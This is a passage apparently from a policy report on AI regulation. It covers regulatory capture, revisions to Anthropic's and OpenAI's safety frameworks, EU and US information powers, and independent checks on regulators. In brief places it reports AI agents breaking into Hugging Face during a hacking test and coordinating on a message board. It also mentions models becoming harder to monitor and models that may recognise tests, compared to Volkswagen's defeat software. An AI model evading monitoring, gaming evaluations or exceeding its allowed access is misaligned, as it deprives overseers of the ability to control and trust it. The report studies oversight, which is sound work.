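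There is a legal reason for the shorter list. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models can discriminate too. But the most advanced models may discriminate in new ways or on a larger scale, so the definition does not settle whether discrimination belongs on the list.

The two sides also describe the drafting differently. The Commission says that 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 participants. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the experts, while civil society groups had far less opportunity to argue their case. Separate workshops are defensible because developers have to carry out the code and know things that others do not, but they also give developers more chances to persuade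 the experts. The result still did not please every developer. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls the code "highly contested" and points out that regulators still depend largely on developers' own reports.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argue more broadly in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use protective technology to influence the law. Some techniques may take a company outside an existing rule, as when it trains on synthetic data and says that privacy law no longer applies. Publishing safety evaluations, alignment methods or open models can influence future rules by encouraging officials to see voluntary, industry-controlled standards as the natural way to regulate AI. Yew and Judge want regulators to examine the business reasons for such techniques and to have the expertise to assess whether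 they work.

Anthropic's biological filters could fit this description and still protect people, since safety work can be genuine even when it benefits a company commercially or politically. The argument describes how influence might operate but doesn't measure how often it does. To show an effect, researchers would need cases in which officials gave up a stricter rule because a voluntary practice seemed good enough.

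### What Anthropic rewrote

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says in it that it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

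Anthropic gave four reasons for the change. Its thresholds had been hard to apply because tests could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards that more capable models would need, such as security against the best-equipped states, might be beyond any one company. And if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by making the higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's intent.

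These are serious reasons, and admitting a problem is better than hiding it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, makes the same point but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The change also shows how little a regulator can rely on such a promise, since Anthropic withdrew the unconditional version before it became hard to keep.

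Smaller revisions matter too. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards rather than a few employees stealing the model. In 2024, it had finished a round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains on its updates page that rushing made the tests worse.

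A July 2026 revision to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose slower growth in computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the pace, but this does not count under the policy because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. The definition also affects outside scrutiny, because the policy requires a full external review only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public report on its risks omits important information.

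Some changes tightened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. Since July the company has had to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Outsiders can therefore follow the revisions closely, which is more than most industries allow, but they have no power to block them.

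### What OpenAI rewrote

OpenAI made its largest changes to its safety framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The new framework allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" capability if the company considers its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI said the labels below "High" had played no part in its decisions.

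The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI may do so only if it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. These conditions limit the adjustment, but a careless company can still lower the standard for a more careful one. A statute that applied to both companies would remove a rival's weaker safeguards as a justification for such changes.

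The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at "Critical" capability, the highest level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, was keeping its largest planned run on hold, and had suspended much of the research on its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

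The framework seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI stopped work it presumably wanted to continue. But OpenAI decided when the threshold applied, which work to stop, and which safeguards were good enough for the work to resume. The halt clause allowed time for a decision but gave no one outside the company a say in it.

### Promises that the law may not reach

SB 53 makes a company follow its published framework, but this may not bind OpenAI to its promise to halt development at the Critical level. That promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says includes practices that go beyond its legal duties. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers the legal duties. It makes a weaker promise, that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks it considers unacceptable.

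If OpenAI broke the halt promise, it might therefore not violate SB 53's duty to follow its framework. California could still act if OpenAI had made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reason is innocent, since the laws define risks differently than the companies do. But this separation lets a company make its most impressive promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another.

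The company can also change the enforceable document. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. A developer could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new threshold the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later, all while complying with its framework. The EU code is somewhat stricter, since a signatory has to send an updated framework to the AI Office within five business days and the office can object that it falls short of the Act.

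### Sensible borrowing or capture

New York's AI safety legislation moved closer to what developers already did when it was amended. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law replaced this ban with California's approach, which requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it.

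Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the change amounts to capture only if the ban would have served the public and the industry brought about the change. The ban would have let the state object to a model that its developer had wrongly judged safe, but the word "unreasonable" is vague, and a cautious company might have held back useful models. Developers and their investors had campaigned against the bill, but Hochul also had reason to match California's rules, and President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws earlier that December. The governor's drafts and correspondence might show which of these mattered.

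A law can reasonably borrow a company's methods, since developers know a lot about how to test models. But it should be independent of the company on matters of value, chiefly which harms count and how much risk the public should bear. One way to check this is to ask people who have not read the companies' frameworks, including people whom AI might harm, to list the risks they consider serious. If the law covers the same risks, the borrowing probably did no damage. If it covers only the risks in the companies' frameworks, lawmakers should have to explain each omission.

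The rules for revision could also let a company tighten its framework immediately but delay any loosening by, say, 60 days, during which the regulator could refuse the change. Developers could reasonably object that their tests go out of date quickly. The delay should therefore apply to thresholds and promised safeguards, but not to replacing a test with a better one.

Lawmakers may soon face the same choice. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation, including outside evaluators who work inside the company and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered its own starting point for shared safety standards.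 Evaluators inside the company would be a stronger check than anything in SB 53 if the law let the government, rather than the developer, choose them and decide what they may see.

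## Can compulsory information powers end the dependence?

A government that wants to choose the evaluators inside a company and decide what they may see needs a law that overrides the company's objections. Banks, carmakers and nuclear operators have been subject to such laws for decades. Under a compulsory information power, a regulator can demand documents, answers, data or access and penalise a firm that refuses or lies, but in most cases the firm still writes the answers.

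### Five instruments and what they reveal

The simplest power is a demand for documents and written answers, but it leaves the regulator dependent on what the company chooses to disclose. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) feared that nozzles on top of some reactors were cracking, and required operators to report what they knew about theirs. The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio argued that the plant could safely keep running past the end of the year, and the NRC let it continue until February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million over its employees' false statements to the NRC.

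A standing duty to report incidents helps a regulator that does not yet know anything has happened. Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise reported the crash but left out that its car had dragged her about 20 feet. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under an agreement with prosecutors over a false report.

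Resident examiners work inside the firm and can see things nobody has written up, but they can still miss a great deal. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London investment office lost at least $6.2 billion on complicated credit bets. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the bets out of routine reports and answered questions with general assurances. It also criticised the examiners for overlooking warnings in the reports they did receive, such as breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

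Regulators can test products directly instead of relying on the firm's account. NHTSA buys new cars from dealers and tests them, so a manufacturer cannot send in a specially prepared one. However, a test covers only what its designers thought to measure, and it provides little evidence of what the company knew.

Whistleblowers can give regulators inside information. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, gave NHTSA internal documents about engines that could seize, and argued that the company was recalling too few cars. Hyundai fired him. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties worth up to $210 million, and a year later NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million. Regulators can protect and reward whistleblowers, but they cannot ensure that one comes forward.

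AI regulators have some of these instruments.

| Instrument | EU AI Office | California under SB 53 | Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document demands | Yes | Only through the attorney general's general powers | Yes |
| Standing incident reports | Yes, for the most powerful models | Yes | No |
| Resident examiners | No | No | No |
| Direct testing | Yes, with access on demand | No | No specific power |
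| Whistleblowers | Secure reporting tool | Legal protection for some staff | No special scheme for AI |

### What the EU can demand

Under the current text of Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

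If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The article mentions access to the model through a programming interface and access to its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, covering the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make a developer switch off its logs so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are trying.

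The Commission can then use Article 93 to require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but the article sets no such condition for a recall. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter. This could be quick, but it lets the company propose its own remedy.

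The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as well as for breaking other rules, even if it was only negligent.

The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the AI Act gives the Commission no direct power to interview people or inspect premises, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority. The Commission can do both under the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms. The July 2026 amendments did not add either power to the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models. Documents might show that OpenAI's staff saw an agent misbehaving in late May, but to learn what they thought of it at the time, the AI Office would probably have to ask them, and they could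 decline.

### The first requests

Accounts give different dates for the EU's first use of these powers, mainly because they describe different events. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports the Commission's public announcement on 1 September. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said in an interview on 26 August, for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives the date as 24 August, which fits Virkkunen's statement.

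The letters went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a Commission spokesman quoted in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name them. All of them seem to have been asked about copyright or general compliance, while developers of the most powerful models also had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission has apparently not published the deadline.

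Virkkunen also explained that some developers received no safety questions because the Commission was already discussing safety closely with them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. So the Commission was using compulsion mainly where cooperation had failed. That is sensible with so few staff, and it gives companies a reason to be forthcoming. But a developer on good terms with officials may then face fewer formal questions, and Kwak would expect that to cause trouble.

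The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that a company that ignored one would receive a second before it risked a fine for not replying.

In October Virkkunen confirmed that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer break-ins after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Article 91 lets the office seek information to find out whether a company has complied, so it did not have to settle first whether the Act covered those incidents.

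In November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced a recall or a fine.

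That is a modest result for a regulator whose spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had reminded companies on 11 September that it could withdraw or recall their models (Cornelißen, 2026). But three months is not long for a first investigation under a new law, and the AI Office did get companies to answer questions that some had previously ignored. In March, an official had said that larger developers were hesitant to share information, even the training data summary that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026).

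### The American powers

The FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. A year later, its staff warned in a report that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information that rivals lacked. In September 2025 the FTC questioned seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about companion chatbots and their effects on children.

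Subpoenas are more adversarial. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC can therefore question individuals, while the AI Office can question only companies. The FTC's consumer protection remit is narrower, though, because a developer could be honest with its customers while running a dangerous model internally.

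California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A model escaping its developer's control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and nobody reported an injury, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the law required a report.

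The federal government briefly imposed a reporting duty of its own. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report large training runs, the measures protecting their models' weights, and safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025; a duty set by statute would have been harder to remove.

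### Knowing what to ask

A demand for documents works best when the regulator already suspects something, and the FAA officials who needed Boeing's figures for MCAS suspected nothing. Asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had is a reasonable way around this, because the Commission does not need to know of any particular incident to ask. The answer still depends on what each company noticed and what it chose to count as an incident.

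Firms that build products on a developer's model can give regulators leads by reporting suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They may notice that a model has changed or that its documentation is wrong, but they seldom see what happens in training. Employees do, and they can report to the AI Office through a secure tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where European protection against retaliation is of little use. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but an engineer on another team who discovers a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

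### Reading the answers

The AI Office also needs staff to read the information it receives. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan. Pisonero Hernández notes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. But the unit still has little more than one person for each company that received a letter in August. The OCC had nearly twice as many examiners at a single bank as the unit had staff, and they missed the London trades.

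If 30 companies each sent 5,000 pages and each page took two minutes to read, the reading would take 5,000 hours, or about three and a half weeks in which all 36 people did nothing else. Other parts of the AI Office would presumably handle the copyright answers, and software can find the important passages much faster. But the staff must also run evaluations, follow up contradictions and keep track of new models, which is harder than reading. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

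The EU has one protection against information overload that American agencies lack when they invite comments. Once the Commission accuses a developer of a violation, the implementing regulation limits the length of the developer's written defence and requires it to be clear and well structured. The limit does not apply to answers to information requests under Article 91, where a company would have the best chance to hide an awkward fact among other material.

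### Checking whether the answers are true

When Facebook sought to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. The Commission approved the purchase. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission then found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million for providing misleading information. The Commission already had the power to punish false answers in 2014, but it discovered this one only when WhatsApp publicly changed its terms.

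Fines for inadequate answers are rarer outside merger reviews. Mondaq's *European Commission imposes unprecedented fine for incomplete information in an antitrust investigation* describes the first in an EU antitrust case, which came only in 2025. Some companies may not answer at all. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had failed to comply with several requests about its management, IT systems and business records. That case concerned foreign subsidies, an area in which the Commission can also inspect premises.

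The Volkswagen fraud shows how much independent measurement can reveal. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory. Their software detected the official test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and fully ran the pollution controls only during that test.

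A request for documents would not have exposed this quickly, because Volkswagen was hiding the software from regulators. After the university published its results in 2014, the company blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a supposed repair. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after California and the EPA had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels. The EPA said the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the limit.

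The International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit group that paid for the study, expected it to show Europeans that diesels sold in America were clean, and the researchers were not looking for fraud. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre had already published road tests in which diesel cars far exceeded the emission limits, but officials did not ask why the cars behaved so differently on the road. A European Parliament inquiry later found that no authority in the EU had searched for cheating software before the American case.

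Article 92 could give the AI Office something like a road test, particularly if evaluators use a developer's model without the developer watching. But AI evaluators face two difficulties that the West Virginia researchers did not. First, the researchers could compare their results with a legal limit in grams, whereas AI evaluators often have to decide for themselves what counts as a dangerous result. Second, even if the developer doesn't know about a test, the model may recognise it, including when the developer never intended it to. The UK's AI Security Institute has already raised the problem of models recognising tests.

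Regulators still depend heavily on what developers say about themselves. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Large fines cannot fully replace that capacity. Suppose a false answer would save a developer €100 million. A fine of €300 million deters it only if the developer expects the regulator to catch more than one such lie in three. If the developer expects the regulator to catch one in ten, the fine would have to exceed €1 billion, which the 3% cap allows only for a company with turnover above €33 billion.

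### What compulsion costs

A regulator that collects companies' secrets becomes a target for thieves. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had been reading the emails of about a hundred of its officials, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back the information they sent the agency electronically. A leak of a frontier model's weights could be much worse, because anyone who obtained them could run the model without its safeguards. The EU's implementing regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols, but it is usually safer to examine weights on the developer's own computers. The evaluators then depend on the developer for the equipment they use to check its model.

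If a regulator keeps trade secrets confidential, a company can hand over its training methods without revealing them to rivals, but independent researchers cannot check the regulator's conclusions. The regulator may then be better informed, with fewer people able to point out its mistakes.

Companies may also write less down. General Motors was slow to recall cars with faulty ignition switches, which the company's compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. NHTSA's investigation in 2014 uncovered a company presentation telling employees to avoid dozens of words in their reports, including "defect". The company's own inquiry heard from staff who took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the lawyers did not want any. The company probably feared lawsuits at least as much as the regulator, but either way, an official who later demands the records will find less in them. AI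 developers have more to lose from such habits than carmakers, since their researchers need to write frankly about failures that nobody yet understands.

The evidence on whether compulsion makes firms less willing to volunteer information is mixed, and little of it concerns AI. Fear of punishment seems to discourage reports. In 1975 the FAA set up a scheme for pilots to report safety problems, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could penalise them, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. A compulsory duty can work if it removes that fear. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents, and promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment. Reports rose from 15 the year before to 980 in the scheme's first year. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so the figures cannot show the effect of either alone.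 Both cases also concern individuals rather than companies.

The EPA offers lower penalties to firms that report their own violations of environmental law. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that factories were more likely to report themselves if the agency had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Pressure seems to have increased voluntary disclosure, at least where reporting brought a clear reward. The study found no evidence that laws keeping companies' internal audits secret made self-reporting more likely.

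It is too early to tell in Brussels. The large developers were already reluctant in March, before the AI Office could compel anything, so there was less voluntary candour to lose than companies sometimes suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic did tell the Commission about their July break-ins before announcing them publicly, but the AI Office's powers were only days from taking effect. If developers start reporting fewer minor incidents now that their answers can lead to fines, the AI Office could copy Denmark and promise not to base penalties on prompt, truthful reports. It would still have to fine companies for incidents they hide, and it would need a way to find those incidents.

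## Which checks keep regulators' judgement independent?

Even truthful reports help little if officials interpret them as the firm would. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts predicted more crashes, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying, relying on Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react. Someone assigned to challenge that assumption might have changed the decision, whereas more data probably would not have.

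### Officials whose job is to disagree

Kwak suggests that agencies appoint independent devil's advocates to argue against decisions the staff are about to make. The staff would then have to defend each decision with evidence rather than admiration for a company's engineers. The role might also help with a problem David Beim found at the New York Fed, where examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses.

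There is little experimental support for using a devil's advocate. Kwak cites a study of mock lawsuits in which Linda Babcock and colleagues made each side list the weaknesses of its own case. This removed the participants' bias in their own favour and made it easier to settle. But the participants were criticising their own positions, whereas a devil's advocate does this for the rest of the group. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than someone playing devil's advocate, so an agency would do better to appoint a genuine sceptic.

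Officials can also listen to a sceptic without changing their policy. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the financial system less stable. A Fed governor and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Fed did not change its policy. A devil's advocate therefore needs some power, such as a right to a written answer before the agency can act.

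An AI regulator's main difficulty is finding someone who knows enough to object but doesn't share the developers' outlook. The AI Office's small evaluation unit could hardly argue against every decision, but it could probably spare one person to oppose the most important ones, such as closing an inquiry or accepting a remedy the developer proposed. That person should challenge strict drafts as well as lenient ones, since an official can also absorb the outlook of people who fear AI.

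In *Regulatory Contrarians*, McDonnell and Schwarcz (2011) describe critics who are attached to a regulator and have privileged access to it, but are independent in their budget, staff or priorities. These contrarians report on what the regulator is getting wrong. McDonnell and Schwarcz find four kinds in finance: ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and researchers. They claim only that contrarians can modestly reduce the risk that regulators fail to adapt.

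One limit of these checks is that they can come too late. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission published a critical report on the agency's supervision of the investment bank Bear Stearns in September 2008, six months after the bank collapsed. An AI contrarian would need to see decisions while the agency could still change them.

### Paying for the other side

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why paying two people to argue opposite sides can be better than paying one person to be neutral. They assume that an investigator's pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose an official has drafted a safety rule. One investigation might find evidence that the rule is too weak, and another might find evidence that it is too strict. Each investigation costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. If both succeed, the evidence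 cancels out and the draft stands.

The official pays a lone investigator only when the draft changes, because a bonus for leaving it alone would reward doing nothing. Once she has found evidence that the rule is too weak, she has an incentive to stop looking, since evidence on the other side would cost her the bonus. Raising the bonus doesn't help. Two rival advocates, each paid for moving the rule in one direction, don't have this problem. Each wins with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so a prize of about 4.2 covers the cost of looking.

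AI developers already pay to have their side argued, so a regulator would mainly need to fund the opposing side. This has been tried to some extent in American insurance regulation. Schwarcz (2013), in *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*, distinguishes two approaches. A government can create an independent office to represent the public, or it can help outside groups take part, for instance by paying their costs.

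In 1991 Texas created the Office of Public Insurance Counsel to challenge the state's insurance regulator. According to its website, the office reviews insurers' rates and policy forms, and can file objections and intervene in rate hearings. Such offices are politically vulnerable. In 2008 the staff of a state review commission proposed merging the Texas office into the regulator, but the commission declined (Insurance Journal, 2008). Stein notes in *Perilous Proxies* that the federal versions created in the 1970s were short-lived, while states still use theirs.

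The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, takes the second approach. NAIC (2026) named 43 consumer representatives for the year and pays for 23 of them to attend its meetings. The programme has run since 1992 on very little money. In PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010), the consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum complained that the programme's $120,000 budget was less than one industry lobbyist's salary. The association also chooses the representatives, so it could avoid its harshest critics.

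Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, report that Schwarcz saw considerable potential in several of these programmes and thought that combining the two most successful forms could work especially well. Carpenter and Moss say the representatives need a common purpose as well as expertise and legitimacy. A common purpose is harder to find for AI than for insurance. Policyholders broadly want fair prices and prompt payment, while people worried about AI may care about jobs, discrimination or catastrophe, so one office could not easily speak for all of them.

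Funding independent specialists is easier than getting them access to evidence. Birnbaum proposed a charge of 50 cents on insurance policies. For AI, a charge of 10 cents a year on each of 100 million accounts would raise $10 million, enough for 20 specialists at $500,000 each. They could seriously challenge a developer's policy team if they could see the same evidence.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1991 proposal for "tripartism" would give a public-interest group the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take violators to court. This bears on judgement because they suspect that regulators often give way to firms simply for the sake of a "conflict-free work life", and giving way would no longer avoid conflict if a third party were involved.

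The firm could try to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the role, so that a group that becomes lenient with the firm can lose its place. This requires several capable groups, and AI may not have many. Full access would also be dangerous if the files showed how to steal a model or use it to build a weapon. A regulator could limit those files to a few vetted members of the group, but those members would then have to criticise the regulator's decisions without telling their own supporters why.

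### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best field evidence on independent checking comes from the western Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly picked about half of 473 plants and worked with the regulator to change this system for them.

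Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore presumably skipping some measurements. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

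The new system cut the share of audits that falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit from 29% to about 6%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings, so those plants risked the most from an honest audit.

The experiment by Duflo and colleagues shows that formal safeguards can fail when the client still picks the auditor. Before the experiment, Gujarat made auditors requalify every two years, barred them from auditing a plant more than three years in a row, and threatened to strike off any who filed false reports. Because the researchers introduced their changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered.

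The results are stronger evidence about incentives than about outlook. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. An auditor who had sincerely adopted the factories' view of pollution would have held it at every plant. But repeating a measurement exposes an error whatever its cause, so the repeated measurements should also catch an honest auditor who has become too trusting.

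AI regulators could fairly easily copy the assignment of auditors and the central fund. Under the EU's code of practice, developers generally appoint their own outside evaluators, as the Gujarat plants did. The AI Office could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a charge on all developers.

Repeat checks would need changes because there are so few developers. If six developers each had one audit a year, and each audit had a 20% chance of being repeated, there would be a 26% chance (0.8^6) that no audit was repeated that year, so the regulator should repeat every audit. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available. There may also be too few experts, whereas Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, plus colleges that never audited these plants and had no business there to lose.

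Repeating a test also settles less for an AI model than for emissions from a chimney or a diesel car, because evaluators who get the same scores may still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release.

### Sending a different inspector

Rotating inspectors limits the relationships they build up with firms. In *A Tale of Repetition* (2014), Ginger Zhe Jin and Jungmin Lee studied restaurant inspections in Florida and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. The gap was wider when the previous inspector had visited more often. It arose partly because some inspectors are stricter than others, and partly because newcomers looked at the restaurant afresh.

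A new inspector may find more violations because the previous one had stopped looking in places where she had never found anything, rather than because she had grown fond of the owner. A companion study by Jin and Lee (2013), *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, supports the first explanation. It found that inspectors detected 11% more violations after Florida gave them a handheld device that listed 1,000 things they might check. A reminder would do little to change the behaviour of an inspector who was deliberately overlooking a friend's violations.

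A regulator with too few inspectors to rotate can therefore use a checklist as a cheap partial substitute. Checklists work less well for AI than for kitchens because they can list only known faults. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, organised themselves on a message board that few people would have thought to look for.

Rotation is feasible for AI. The AI Office's 36 evaluators could form three teams of 12, each covering two of six developers and moving to another pair every two years. A team would spend four years away from a developer before returning. The usual objection is that newcomers lack the old team's knowledge. They would lack its understanding of how the company works and whom to ask, but detailed knowledge of a particular model soon goes out of date anyway because AI is improving so fast.

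Rotating officials between AI developers can break up friendships with company staff, but it keeps the officials inside the same industry. An official who thinks like an AI engineer will still think that way at the next company. Correcting that shared outlook takes people from outside the industry.

### What AI law provides so far

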